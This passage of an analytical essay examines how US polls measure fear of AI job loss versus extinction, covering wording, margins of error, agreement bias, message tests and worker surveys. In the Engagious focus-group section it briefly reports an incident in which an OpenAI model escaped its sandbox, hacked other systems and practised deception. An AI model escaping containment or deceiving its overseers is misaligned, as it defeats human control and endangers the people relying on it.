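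Weighting makes the true margin of error larger. In Annenberg's summer survey, weighting and other features of the design multiplied the variance by 1.67, which multiplied the margin by √1.67, or 1.29. If the same was true of The Argument's poll, its margin was about 2.1 points. EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) gives a margin of 3.3 points for Quinnipiac's March poll. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between 27% and 73% is √(2.1² + 3.3²), or 3.9 points. The actual difference of 46 points is too large to be due to chance.

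The two polls covered different populations, but that can't account for the gap either. The Argument surveyed registered voters, while Quinnipiac surveyed all adults, and people who aren't registered may be more afraid of AI. But even if a third of adults weren't registered and all of them thought extinction likely, the share of all adults who thought so would be only 51% (two thirds of 27%, plus 33%).

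Recent events probably explain part of it. Shortly before Politico's fieldwork in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", Landymore reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Quinnipiac's release also mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The Argument had finished its poll three months earlier. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, suggests that opinion was moving.

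Comparing polls taken at about the same time helps to separate the effect of wording from the effect of events. In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Even the liberal figure was 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country. Unless moderates were more worried than either group, YouGov's overall figure must have been lower still. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten human survival", is a weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race", so more people can be concerned about it. Polls from early 2023 show a similar pattern. Worry was more common in Monmouth's January poll, which also used the words "could" and "threat", than in YouGov's April poll, although there had been more publicity by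 April.

The interview method may also affect the answers. Quinnipiac polled by telephone in March, while YouGov polls online. Some people may give a stranger on the phone the answer they think a responsible person would give. None of these pollsters asked similar people the same extinction question by phone and online at the same time, so we can only guess at the effect here.

Events can't explain every difference between polls. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Argument's figure about seven months later was half that, even though publicity about AI in the meantime had done little to reassure people. The polls sampled different populations, which may account for some of the drop, but differences in the questions probably account for more.

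### Leading questions and agreement bias

Campaign groups have asked some of the most leading questions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. It gave examples, including developing biological and nuclear weapons and blackmailing users, but no reasons to doubt the danger. Sixty-three percent said yes (the same as Politico's figure, by coincidence), 17% said no and 20% were unsure. It's hard to deny that AI *could* be used dangerously, and a respondent thinking only of blackmail could truthfully say yes.

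A condition in the question can also raise the figure. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Suppose someone thinks such harm is 80% likely without safeguards and impossible with them, and sees a 25% chance that nobody will build them. They would put the overall probability of harm at 20%, but could still answer "very likely". The result therefore measures how many people think AI would be dangerous without safeguards, which may be more than the number who expect a disaster.

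Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. The Yahoo/YouGov poll may contain an example. Besides expecting loss of control and destruction, majorities thought it likely that AI would do any intellectual task a human can (64%) and help to cure cancer and stop climate change (60%). A person can consistently believe all four, since AI could bring the benefits before the destruction, but some people may have ticked "somewhat likely" all the way down the list without considering each statement.

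Despite agreement bias, people do reject statements they dislike. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it.

A pollster can measure the bias toward agreeing by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If 60% of the first half agree that AI will threaten human survival and 50% of the second half agree that it won't, at least 10% of people would presumably have agreed with whichever statement they were given. A question that offers both views as options, such as Pew's about more or fewer jobs, avoids the problem.

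### "Somewhat" and "don't know"

"Somewhat concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to real worry, and pollsters usually combine it with "very concerned" in the headline figure. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% were very concerned about AI ending humanity and 45% were at least somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked about the threat to human survival, 38% were very concerned and 73% were at least somewhat concerned. The polls differ by 20 points on "very concerned" alone, so mild answers don't explain the whole gap. People also differ in what they mean by "very", but giving both figures shows how much of a headline depends on the milder answer.

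Pollsters also differ in how easy they make it for people to say they have no opinion. In May, CBS News (2026) asked American adults whether AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. For replacing human workers, 78% said yes and 22% said no. The yes and no answers add up to 100% for every purpose, so people who didn't know either had to guess or were left out of the results.

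Pew and Quinnipiac University, which polled in March, found almost the same share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs, at 71% and 70%. But 14% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while only 5% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among those who gave a definite answer, 83% of Pew's respondents and 74% of Quinnipiac's expected fewer jobs. Many people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have told Quinnipiac's interviewers that AI would make little difference, an answer 18% of its respondents gave.

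A "don't know" option has a smaller effect on the extinction figures. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a November survey of 1,989 adults, 43% were concerned about extinction and 11% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure raises the 43% to 48%, still far below Quinnipiac's 73%.

### Criticism of YouGov's extinction item

YouGov asks people how concerned they are, "if at all", about "the possibility" of AI ending the human race. The question specifies a clear outcome, and "if at all" makes it easier for people to say they aren't concerned. Critics object that the word "possibility" can lead people to rate how terrible extinction would be, however unlikely they think it is. People may also guess that the pollster wants to know whether they take AI's dangers seriously, and answer that question instead. On this view, the question overstates how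 many people live with the fear.

Another objection is that many respondents have never thought about the subject, so they make up an answer on the spot and might give a different one next week. The share who were very concerned was 18% in April 2023, November 2023 and spring 2026, which seems to count against this. But the share could also stay the same if similar numbers of people changed their minds in each direction, so only repeated interviews with the same people could show whether individual answers are stable.

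Naming AI in a survey question may lead more people to say they are concerned. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that *a technology* would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would do so. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should have been at least as high as the second. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but YouGov found the same pattern in April 2023, when it asked about extinction with and without naming a cause.

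The item is still useful, especially for measuring change. YouGov has asked it in nearly the same words for more than three years, and a constant flaw affects a trend less than it affects an estimate of how many people hold the fear.

### Rules for comparing two percentages

1. Read the questions before the headlines. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) is about the Reuters/Ipsos question on jobs in people's *households*, so the figure shouldn't stand next to one for people's own jobs.
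2. Compare expectation with expectation and concern with concern. Pew's 71% and Gallup's 79% are a reasonable pair once the different time periods are clear. Pew's 71% and Quinnipiac's 73% are not, although both are from the same summer and autumn and look as if they show equal fear of job losses and extinction.
3. Put both percentages on the same base. If one pollster asked only workers, recalculate the other figure for workers, or leave the comparison out.
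4. Draw the line in the same place. Compare "very concerned" with "very concerned", and give the combined figure separately.
5. Calculate the result with and without people who had no opinion. If the order of the two polls changes, say so.
6. Check what happened between the fieldwork dates, which can be weeks before publication. AP-NORC published its survey on 8 October but finished interviewing on 28 September.
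7. Calculate the margin for the difference last. Pew's margin of 1.8 points and Quinnipiac's of 3.3 give about 3.8, so the one-point difference between their figures for fewer jobs tells us nothing. A difference larger than the margin still needs an explanation, and wording is the first place to look.
8. If the questions don't match, report both results with their wording. Don't average them. The average of 27% and 73% is 50%, which isn't an estimate of concern about extinction or of how many people think it likely.

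## Comparing how people rank jobs and extinction

Researchers and campaigners often say that the public worries more about AI taking jobs than about AI causing extinction. The best evidence comes from asking the same people about both. Researchers have asked people to rate a list of AI's possible harms, name the issues that matter most to them, and pick the warnings most likely to make them act. Jobs usually rank above extinction, but part of the gap comes from how researchers choose the list or word the question.

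### Job loss came first among 20 harms

The Anthropic Public Record, a survey series by the AI company Anthropic, is far larger than most polls on the subject. For the first wave, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents selected all the harms that personally concerned them from a list of 20 possible harms from AI, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, so its percentages include people who were only "somewhat worried".

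Job loss ranked first, with 64% worried about it. Cognitive dependency, or relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves, ranked second at 56%, and misinformation ranked third at 52%. Job loss also ranked first among Democrats (67%), among Republicans (62%), and in every state.

Fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. The share worried about it must be between 25% and 50%, because every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents and only the top three worried a majority. Job loss was therefore ahead by 14 to 39 points. Anthropic concluded that Americans were more concerned about people misusing AI than about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

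Chance can't explain a lead of that size. The national margin of error was 0.6 points, a little wider than the 0.43 points for a simple random sample, partly because YouGov drew a separate sample in each state and gave small states far more than their share of interviews. State margins went up to 9.1 points, more than job loss's national lead over dependency. The order in any one small state is therefore weak evidence, but chance is a less likely explanation for job loss leading in all of them.

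The survey describes opinion in late 2025, before the public warnings about AI in September 2026, and its respondents came from YouGov's opt-in panel.

### The filter for personal concern

Asking people to flag what "personally" concerned them may have led more of them to flag job loss. Some respondents would have taken this to mean "I feel concerned about it", and others "it could affect me". A nurse who read it the second way might flag job loss because AI could replace her husband, a taxi driver, and skip rogue AI because it doesn't threaten her in particular, even though it could kill her too.

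A filter like this can by itself create a gap between two equally common worries. Suppose that, if asked directly, 60% of people would say they were worried about job loss and 60% would say the same about rogue AI. If nine in ten of the first group flag job loss but only six in ten of the second flag rogue AI, the published figures will be 54% and 36%.

The filter probably doesn't explain all of job loss's lead over rogue AI. Annenberg found that 29% of adults worried about their own job or hours, and Reuters/Ipsos found that 53% worried about jobs in their household. Both figures are below the Public Record's 64% for job loss, so at least some of its respondents must have flagged job loss as a problem for other people. Anyone who read the question that broadly could also have flagged rogue AI.

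The length of the list may also matter, because people with 20 items to get through may flag the ones they recognise and move on. Anthropic points out that the most common fears were about harms that earlier technologies had already caused, such as automation eliminating jobs and social media spreading misinformation. Respondents can understand "job loss" immediately but have to stop and think about what "going rogue" would involve. A pollster could measure both effects by giving a random half of the sample the list with the filter and asking the other half to rate every item without it.

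### Splitting catastrophe into several items

A fear can also rank lower because the pollster split it into several items. Suppose people can tick up to three worries on a list, and 30% tick "AI takes people's jobs". Catastrophe appears as three items: "AI escapes human control" (20%), "terrorists use AI to kill millions" (18%) and "AI causes human extinction" (15%). Jobs would rank first by ten points.

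The chart wouldn't show what share of people ticked at least one of the catastrophes. If everyone who ticked the second or third had also ticked the first, that share would be 20%. If nobody ticked more than one, which would have to be true if the pollster allowed only one tick per person, it would be 20 + 18 + 15, or 53%. If the three choices were unrelated, it would be 1 − (0.80 × 0.82 × 0.85), or about 44%. Catastrophe would rank behind jobs in the first case and well ahead in the other two, although the chart would be the same in all three.

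The pollster can find the share of people who chose at least one of the items by going back to the individual answers and counting each person once. Anyone who has only the published percentages can work out that this share is at least the largest percentage and at most the sum of them all. Splitting can also lower the rank of jobs, if a list has separate items for the respondent's own job, her children's prospects and national unemployment.

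In the Public Record, terrorism and rogue AI were separate items, and between 25% and 50% of respondents worried about each. The share worried about at least one could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly everyone, so it may have been higher than the 64% for job loss. Not all of those people feared a catastrophe, since a terrorist attack planned with AI might kill ten people or ten million. Splitting these risks into separate items also distorts the results less in a survey where people can select as many harms as they like, because they don't have to choose between them.

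### Making people choose between the two

When a survey asks about each worry separately, the percentages don't show how many people put jobs first. If 64% of people worry about job loss and 40% about rogue AI, up to 36% could worry about rogue AI but not jobs. Others would worry about both, and the percentages don't show which worries them more.

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a July post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, describes a poll question on whether voters worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. Voters "leaned" towards the economy, which suggests a modest lead. Both options are broader than jobs and extinction, since economic disruption could include a stock market crash, and people might lose control of AI without anyone dying.

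Jobs are not always people's top worry about AI, even where they rank above catastrophe. According to the same post, voters worried most about whether they could trust and rely on the models, and job displacement came second. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, the most common reason people gave, in their own words, for considering the risks high was the erosion of human skills and connections. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

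People tend to worry more about jobs than extinction when asked about jobs in general, but the order can also reverse when they are asked about their own job. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 36% of workers were concerned about their own job, hours or pay, while 45% of all adults were concerned about AI ending the human race.

### Two polls from September 2026

Two polls taken after the Public Record suggest that loss of control had become a mainstream worry by the autumn of 2026. Fewer than half of the Public Record's respondents had worried about AI going rogue, but most Americans in the September poll by CBS News worried about AI harming people on its own. They were also concerned about AI taking jobs, and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. Opinion may have changed in the ten months between the two surveys, but the CBS question was also worded more mildly. Both fears were clearly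 common by then, but these results don't show which was more common.

In AP-NORC's poll, eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to prioritise human control of AI, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Labow notes that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both goals.

People did rate some goals lower than others. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half gave high priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But when eight in ten people put two goals near the top of the scale, the totals leave little room for a difference to show. Someone who thinks protecting workers is extremely important and human control is very important counts once towards each total, and so does someone who rates them the other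 way round.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota quoted in Fortune, was mainly concerned about the loss of jobs, including his own, and could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. But he also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots "came back and killed everybody". If he told a pollster that protecting workers and keeping AI under human control were both very important, his answers would not show that he was more concerned about jobs.

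Answers to a question about the government's priorities also depend on what people think governments are for. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a lot about jobs but often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. A worker who thinks that way might be very afraid of losing her job but see little role for the government in saving it. She may still look to the government to prevent an AI takeover, because retraining wouldn't protect her from one.

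### Believing in extinction without voting on it

AI usually ranks low when pollsters ask people which issues matter most to them. In The Argument's mid-2026 poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues, but only about 2% did both.

About 7% of voters who thought AI would probably end humanity (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even so, the voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

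The poll doesn't show that jobs matter more to voters than extinction. Lists of political issues usually include jobs or the economy. If this one did, a voter who feared that AI would take her job could have chosen that issue instead of AI, while a voter who feared extinction had no other obvious choice. At most 6% had extinction by AI in mind when they chose their top two issues, but the share with job losses from AI in mind could be much higher. The same ambiguity arises in the five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, where people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Some of those who named unemployment may have been thinking of AI.

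Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened.

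This explanation works better for jobs than for extinction. Voters can change their minds after seeing a neighbour lose a job to AI. Because nobody would survive extinction, only a smaller disaster or a near miss could make that danger feel real. Some voters may also have good reasons for leaving AI out of their top two. Someone who expects extinction in 200 years, or who thinks no politician can prevent it, might sensibly vote on health care.

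### AI and a loved one's illness

In the Survey of American Fears, an annual poll by Chapman University, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI harming the economy seventh. Both ranked above "people I love dying" and a loved one becoming seriously ill, but below corrupt government officials and US involvement in another world war. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) covered the poll in October 2026 under a headline that seems to contradict The Argument's 6%. It described Americans as more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer, though the headline writer added the reference to cancer.

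Neither of the survey's two AI fears was about extinction. Harm to the economy comes closest to job loss, but it could also mean inflation or a crash. The survey therefore doesn't show whether Americans fear extinction more than illness, and it only slightly supports the idea that they fear job losses more than illness.

Lists like this usually rank fears by how many people report them, not by how strongly people feel them. A father who says he is afraid of AI harming the economy and of his daughter falling ill would count once towards each fear, even if he lay awake only over his daughter. If slightly more people report the fear about the economy, it will rank higher, even if hardly anyone fears it more than illness in the family.

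A fear can also climb the ranking because others have declined. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, warned that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story", since many fears had become less common that year. Fewer Americans listed air pollution or terrorist attacks, for example, so fear of AI could have risen relative to both without becoming more common.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

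Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, want the public to press for rules on AI, and they tested which warnings would help persuade people to do so. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction.

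The researchers used a technique called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw a given message 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" choices from its "most compelling" choices and divide by the number of times it was shown. For example, a message with 900 "most" and 600 "least" choices out of 3,500 showings would score about 0.09. A score of zero means that people chose the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

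Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract exaggerates in calling it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

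These scores are relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero, and some theme must come last even if people find every message alarming. The test shows that existential risk was less compelling than jobs, but not that people were indifferent to it.

Three messages are also very few to judge a theme by. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. One clumsy message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, although the researchers found that theme generally mattered more than style.

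The six themes also divide catastrophe between weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, while work has only one theme. A terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon could cause mass death, so some people who fear catastrophe may have chosen the messages about weapons of mass destruction over those about existential risk. The weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

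### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people resist warnings about extinction. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. A warning that everyone will die might catch people's attention and then make them look for reasons to ignore it.

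Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and most people would guess far less. Some catastrophe scenarios involve AI systems that improve themselves faster and faster, which may seem absurd to people who don't have a feel for that kind of growth.

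The last explanation relies on the self-reference effect, which makes information easier to remember and engage with when people can relate it to their own lives. Most adults have had a job or looked for one, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The closest most people have come is seeing one in a film, which may make the danger seem like fiction.

The test didn't measure fear of death, understanding of exponential growth or personal relevance, so it can't show which explanation is right. Its results count somewhat against the fear-of-death explanation, because weapons of mass destruction are as strong a reminder of death as extinction, yet warnings about them did better. Focus group participants also repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, so children's deaths didn't put them off either. The self-reference effect fits these results more easily,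 because parents can imagine losing a child and most people have heard of Hiroshima.

### What changed when a real incident entered the script

If extinction warnings fail because they seem unreal, a real event should make them more convincing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence for this. The research firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment.

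In July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the August groups, more details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), hacked others and practised deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

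The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Either change could have made the rest more persuasive. Focus groups are also small, and their members don't represent the country. Still, such a large change in reaction within a few weeks suggests that people can take catastrophe seriously.

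Engagious still recommends starting with present problems, including jobs and harm to children, then describing the incident, and only then raising future catastrophes. That fits Seismic's test, in which warnings about jobs and children did best. But the two tests support different conclusions about whether campaigners should mention catastrophe at all. This may be because most people in Seismic's test probably read the extinction warnings without a recent example in mind.

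The July groups also supported all six safety policies the firm described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That is another reason not to treat the eight-in-ten support for human control in AP-NORC's poll as a measure of fear.

### Weak messages and weak concern

Message tests measure what persuades people, which can differ a lot from what worries them. For example, the message "AI is making people dumber" did poorly in the July focus groups because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. Yet cognitive dependency, a similar idea, came second in the Public Record, with 56% worried about it.

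The same may be true of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60% in various polls, about as high as the 57% concerned about jobs in their own survey. A message about extinction can fail with people who already fear it, because they learn nothing new from it or don't believe that a petition would help. Theusch said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels that way might find a message about jobs a better reason to contact a politician, but still fear catastrophe more than job loss.

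The August results also don't show that people were already worried about catastrophe, because a vivid story can worry people who had no such concern before they heard it.

Researchers could separate the effect of concern from the effect of the message by asking people, a week before the test, how worried they are about each danger. They would then randomly assign each person to see a message about jobs, a message about extinction, or no message, and offer everyone a real petition to sign. If the extinction message didn't increase signing even among people who had said they were very worried about extinction, the message or a sense of helplessness would explain the failure. If it increased signing only among those people, weak concern would better explain why it failed with everyone else.

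## Finding out who worries about jobs

In the Public Record survey of late 2025, Anthropic found that the share of people worried about job loss ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, a narrower range than one might expect. People in households with children were slightly less likely to worry than those without (59% against 66%). Occupation, education, age, income and use of AI also predict worry, but how strongly, and even in which direction, can depend on whose job the question is about.

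Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, which covered both jobs in general and workers' own jobs, allows a comparison of many groups.

| Group | Expect fewer job opportunities | Workers concerned about their own job |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% |
| Four-year college degree | 73% | 30% |
| No degree | 68% | 30% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 72% | 30% |
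| $50,000 to $100,000 | 76% | 32% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 71% | 31% |
| Over $200,000 | 63% | 21% |
| Women | 74% | 39% |
| Men | 65% | 23% |

The margin of error for the 800 workers was 4.3 points. If they split into two equal groups, the margin for the difference between them would be about 8.6 points, and it would be wider for unequal groups. The 16-point gap between women and men is therefore the clearest in the right-hand column. AI use at work is unlikely to explain it in any simple way, because fewer of the women used AI in their jobs (28%, against 36% of the men).

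### Occupation

White-collar workers worry more about their own jobs than blue-collar workers do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 9% of each group were very concerned, but 23% of white-collar workers were somewhat concerned, compared with 13% of blue-collar workers.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a similar gap from a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Forty percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. The figures pool the four countries, and the Indian respondents were disproportionately educated city dwellers, 84% of them in white-collar jobs. If Indian workers in all types of jobs are more worried about being replaced than workers elsewhere, including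 them would raise the white-collar figure more than the figure for manual and service workers.

Exposure, meaning how much of a job's work AI can do or already does, is a finer measure than whether the job is blue-collar or white-collar. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Workers in more exposed occupations, where language models could in principle halve the time that many tasks take, averaged 21%, and those in less exposed occupations averaged 16%.

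### What 81,000 Claude users said

By far the largest study of occupation and worry draws on interviews with users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The company's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that an AI interviewer talked to 80,508 of them in December 2025. They lived in 159 countries and spoke 70 languages.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to infer from interview transcripts what respondents did for a living and whether they thought AI threatened their jobs, because the interviewer didn't ask about either directly. Claude inferred occupations from answers to the opening question, "What's the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?", and from passing remarks about work. It counted people as worried about their own jobs if they said AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or probably would soon. A fifth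 of respondents fell into a broader category, concern about economic displacement, which included people worried about others, such as a software developer who feared that companies would use AI to replace junior staff.

The researchers compared worry about one's own role with "observed exposure", which is roughly the percentage of a job's tasks for which people use Claude. Anthropic counts a job as more exposed if people use AI for its tasks at work and let it do more of each task. Across all occupations, the share of people who described a threat to their role rose by 1.3 percentage points for every ten points of exposure. Elementary school teachers, for example, were less worried than software engineers.

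The study also found that people in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Both results can be true only if few people mentioned it. The fitted line would rise by just 13 percentage points even if exposure ran from 0 to 100%. A threefold difference of 13 points would mean about 6.5% against 19.5%, and the real figures may be lower.

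These figures count only what people mentioned. A software engineer who has just described using Claude to write code is already talking about her job, so she is more likely to mention its future. A teacher who described asking for a lasagne recipe might be just as worried but not say so. Exposure could therefore increase mentions of the threat without increasing worry. Claude could also have guessed some occupations wrongly, for instance by mistaking a hobbyist who debugs a game at weekends for a professional programmer.

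Everyone in the sample had a personal Claude account and volunteered for an interview, which is a bigger problem that better inference wouldn't fix. The sample couldn't include an illustrator who refuses to use AI because it is ruining her trade, or a warehouse worker who has never had a use for it. Although the study is good evidence that worry follows exposure among Claude users, it can't reliably show how many workers are worried.

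A later survey by Anthropic (2026), launched in April, asked Claude users direct questions and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. Asked for the reasons behind their forecasts, only 38% of that group pointed to AI, so about 4% of the sample expected to lose their job to AI within the year. A pollster who asks about job loss without mentioning a cause could easily overstate worry about AI. The direct questions made the answers more reliable, but the sample was still not typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, which account for 4% of American jobs, and only 12% of respondents were women.

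### Education and income

In the Public Record, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. Anthropic takes this as a sign that workers worry most when their work overlaps most with what AI can do. In May 2026, CBS News found that 73% of white graduates and 66% of white non-graduates expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. It did not publish this split for other respondents.

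In Quinnipiac's poll, workers with and without a degree were equally concerned about their own jobs, and non-graduates were more often *very* concerned (12% against 7%), though the poll could have missed a gap of several points. If overlap with AI fully explained the education gap, graduates should have been more concerned. The Public Record's question didn't specify whose job was at risk, so the education gap may reflect what graduates believe about the economy more than fear for themselves. Graduates may simply have read more about AI and layoffs.

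In the Quinnipiac poll, white-collar work predicted concern but having a degree did not. Both can be true because many office workers have no degree. Ruth, the hypothetical payroll clerk, might be one of them, and software could replace her long before it replaces a surgeon.

About three in ten workers in each household income group up to $200,000 were concerned about their own job, compared with 21% of those with higher incomes. The share who were very concerned fell with each step up in income, from 14% in the poorest group to 6% in the richest. Yet 62% of the richest group used AI at work, against 11% of the poorest. High earners may hold senior jobs they consider safe, or have savings that would make losing a job less frightening. A question about concern can't distinguish between these explanations. Household income also includes a spouse's earnings, so some people in the top group have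 badly paid jobs.

### People who use AI

In the Public Record, people who used AI at work every day were less likely to be worried about job loss (54%) than people who didn't use AI at all (70%). This is hard to reconcile with the results on occupation, since people in exposed jobs tend to use AI more.

Both patterns could hold at once. For example, translators might worry more than gardeners, even if translators who use AI worry less than those who avoid it. Anthropic suggests that users may worry less because they learn to make AI help with their work instead of replacing it, or because they find out how much it gets wrong. The comparison also isn't restricted to workers, so the non-users include retired people, while everyone who uses AI daily at work has a job.

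Worry may also reduce use, because people who dislike AI avoid it. Two further results from the Public Record support this. People who used AI daily at work were also 16 points less likely to worry about becoming dependent on it (46% against 62%), the same gap as for job loss. And the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms listed. Seeing AI make mistakes at work might reassure people about their jobs, but it would hardly reassure them about terrorism. These heavy users were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early to take up new technology, compared with 30% of the public. A generally positive view of technology probably explains a good part of the gap.

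Hartley and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Workers who used generative AI in their jobs estimated, on average, a 25% chance of losing their job to it, compared with 18% among non-users. Much of the difference arose because more non-users felt safe, with 53% of them putting the chance below 5%, compared with 40% of users.

The most likely reason for the conflict is, again, that the questions covered different people's jobs. Hartley and colleagues asked workers about their own jobs, while people in the Public Record could flag job loss as a problem for anyone. A copywriter who uses AI every day may fear for her own job but not for the economy, while a gardener who never uses it may feel secure in his job but worry about the economy.

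Among workers who used AI, fear also rose with the time they spent on it. Those who used it for ten more hours a week gave estimates 3.2 points higher, after Hartley and colleagues controlled for broad occupation group, gender, race, age and education. The effect is modest, because the typical user spent five hours a week on AI. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, and less likely to use it for help with writing (34%, compared with 49% of the less fearful). The researchers think that workers who watch AI do the core of their job conclude that it could replace them, while those who use it for drafting see it as an aid.

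Layoffs don't seem to be the cause. In occupations more exposed to AI, Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in job postings through February 2025 or rise in job losses through the end of that year. They acknowledge that other researchers have found harm to young and entry-level workers, and they did find a statistically significant fall in postings when they measured exposure with Anthropic's score.

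Results from Claude users are mixed. In the 81,000 interviews, people whose work had sped up most and people whom AI had slowed down were both more worried than those who had noticed little change. The slowed-down group included artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help but feared it would take their commissions. In the later survey, however, people who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their job security and pay than those who worked through tasks with it. Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more, although the pattern held after it accounted for how long people had been using Claude.

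### Three polls that disagree about age

Three American polls from the spring and early summer of 2026 disagree about whether young adults are unusually pessimistic about jobs.

| | Quinnipiac University | CBS News | McClain and Park |
|---|---|---|---|
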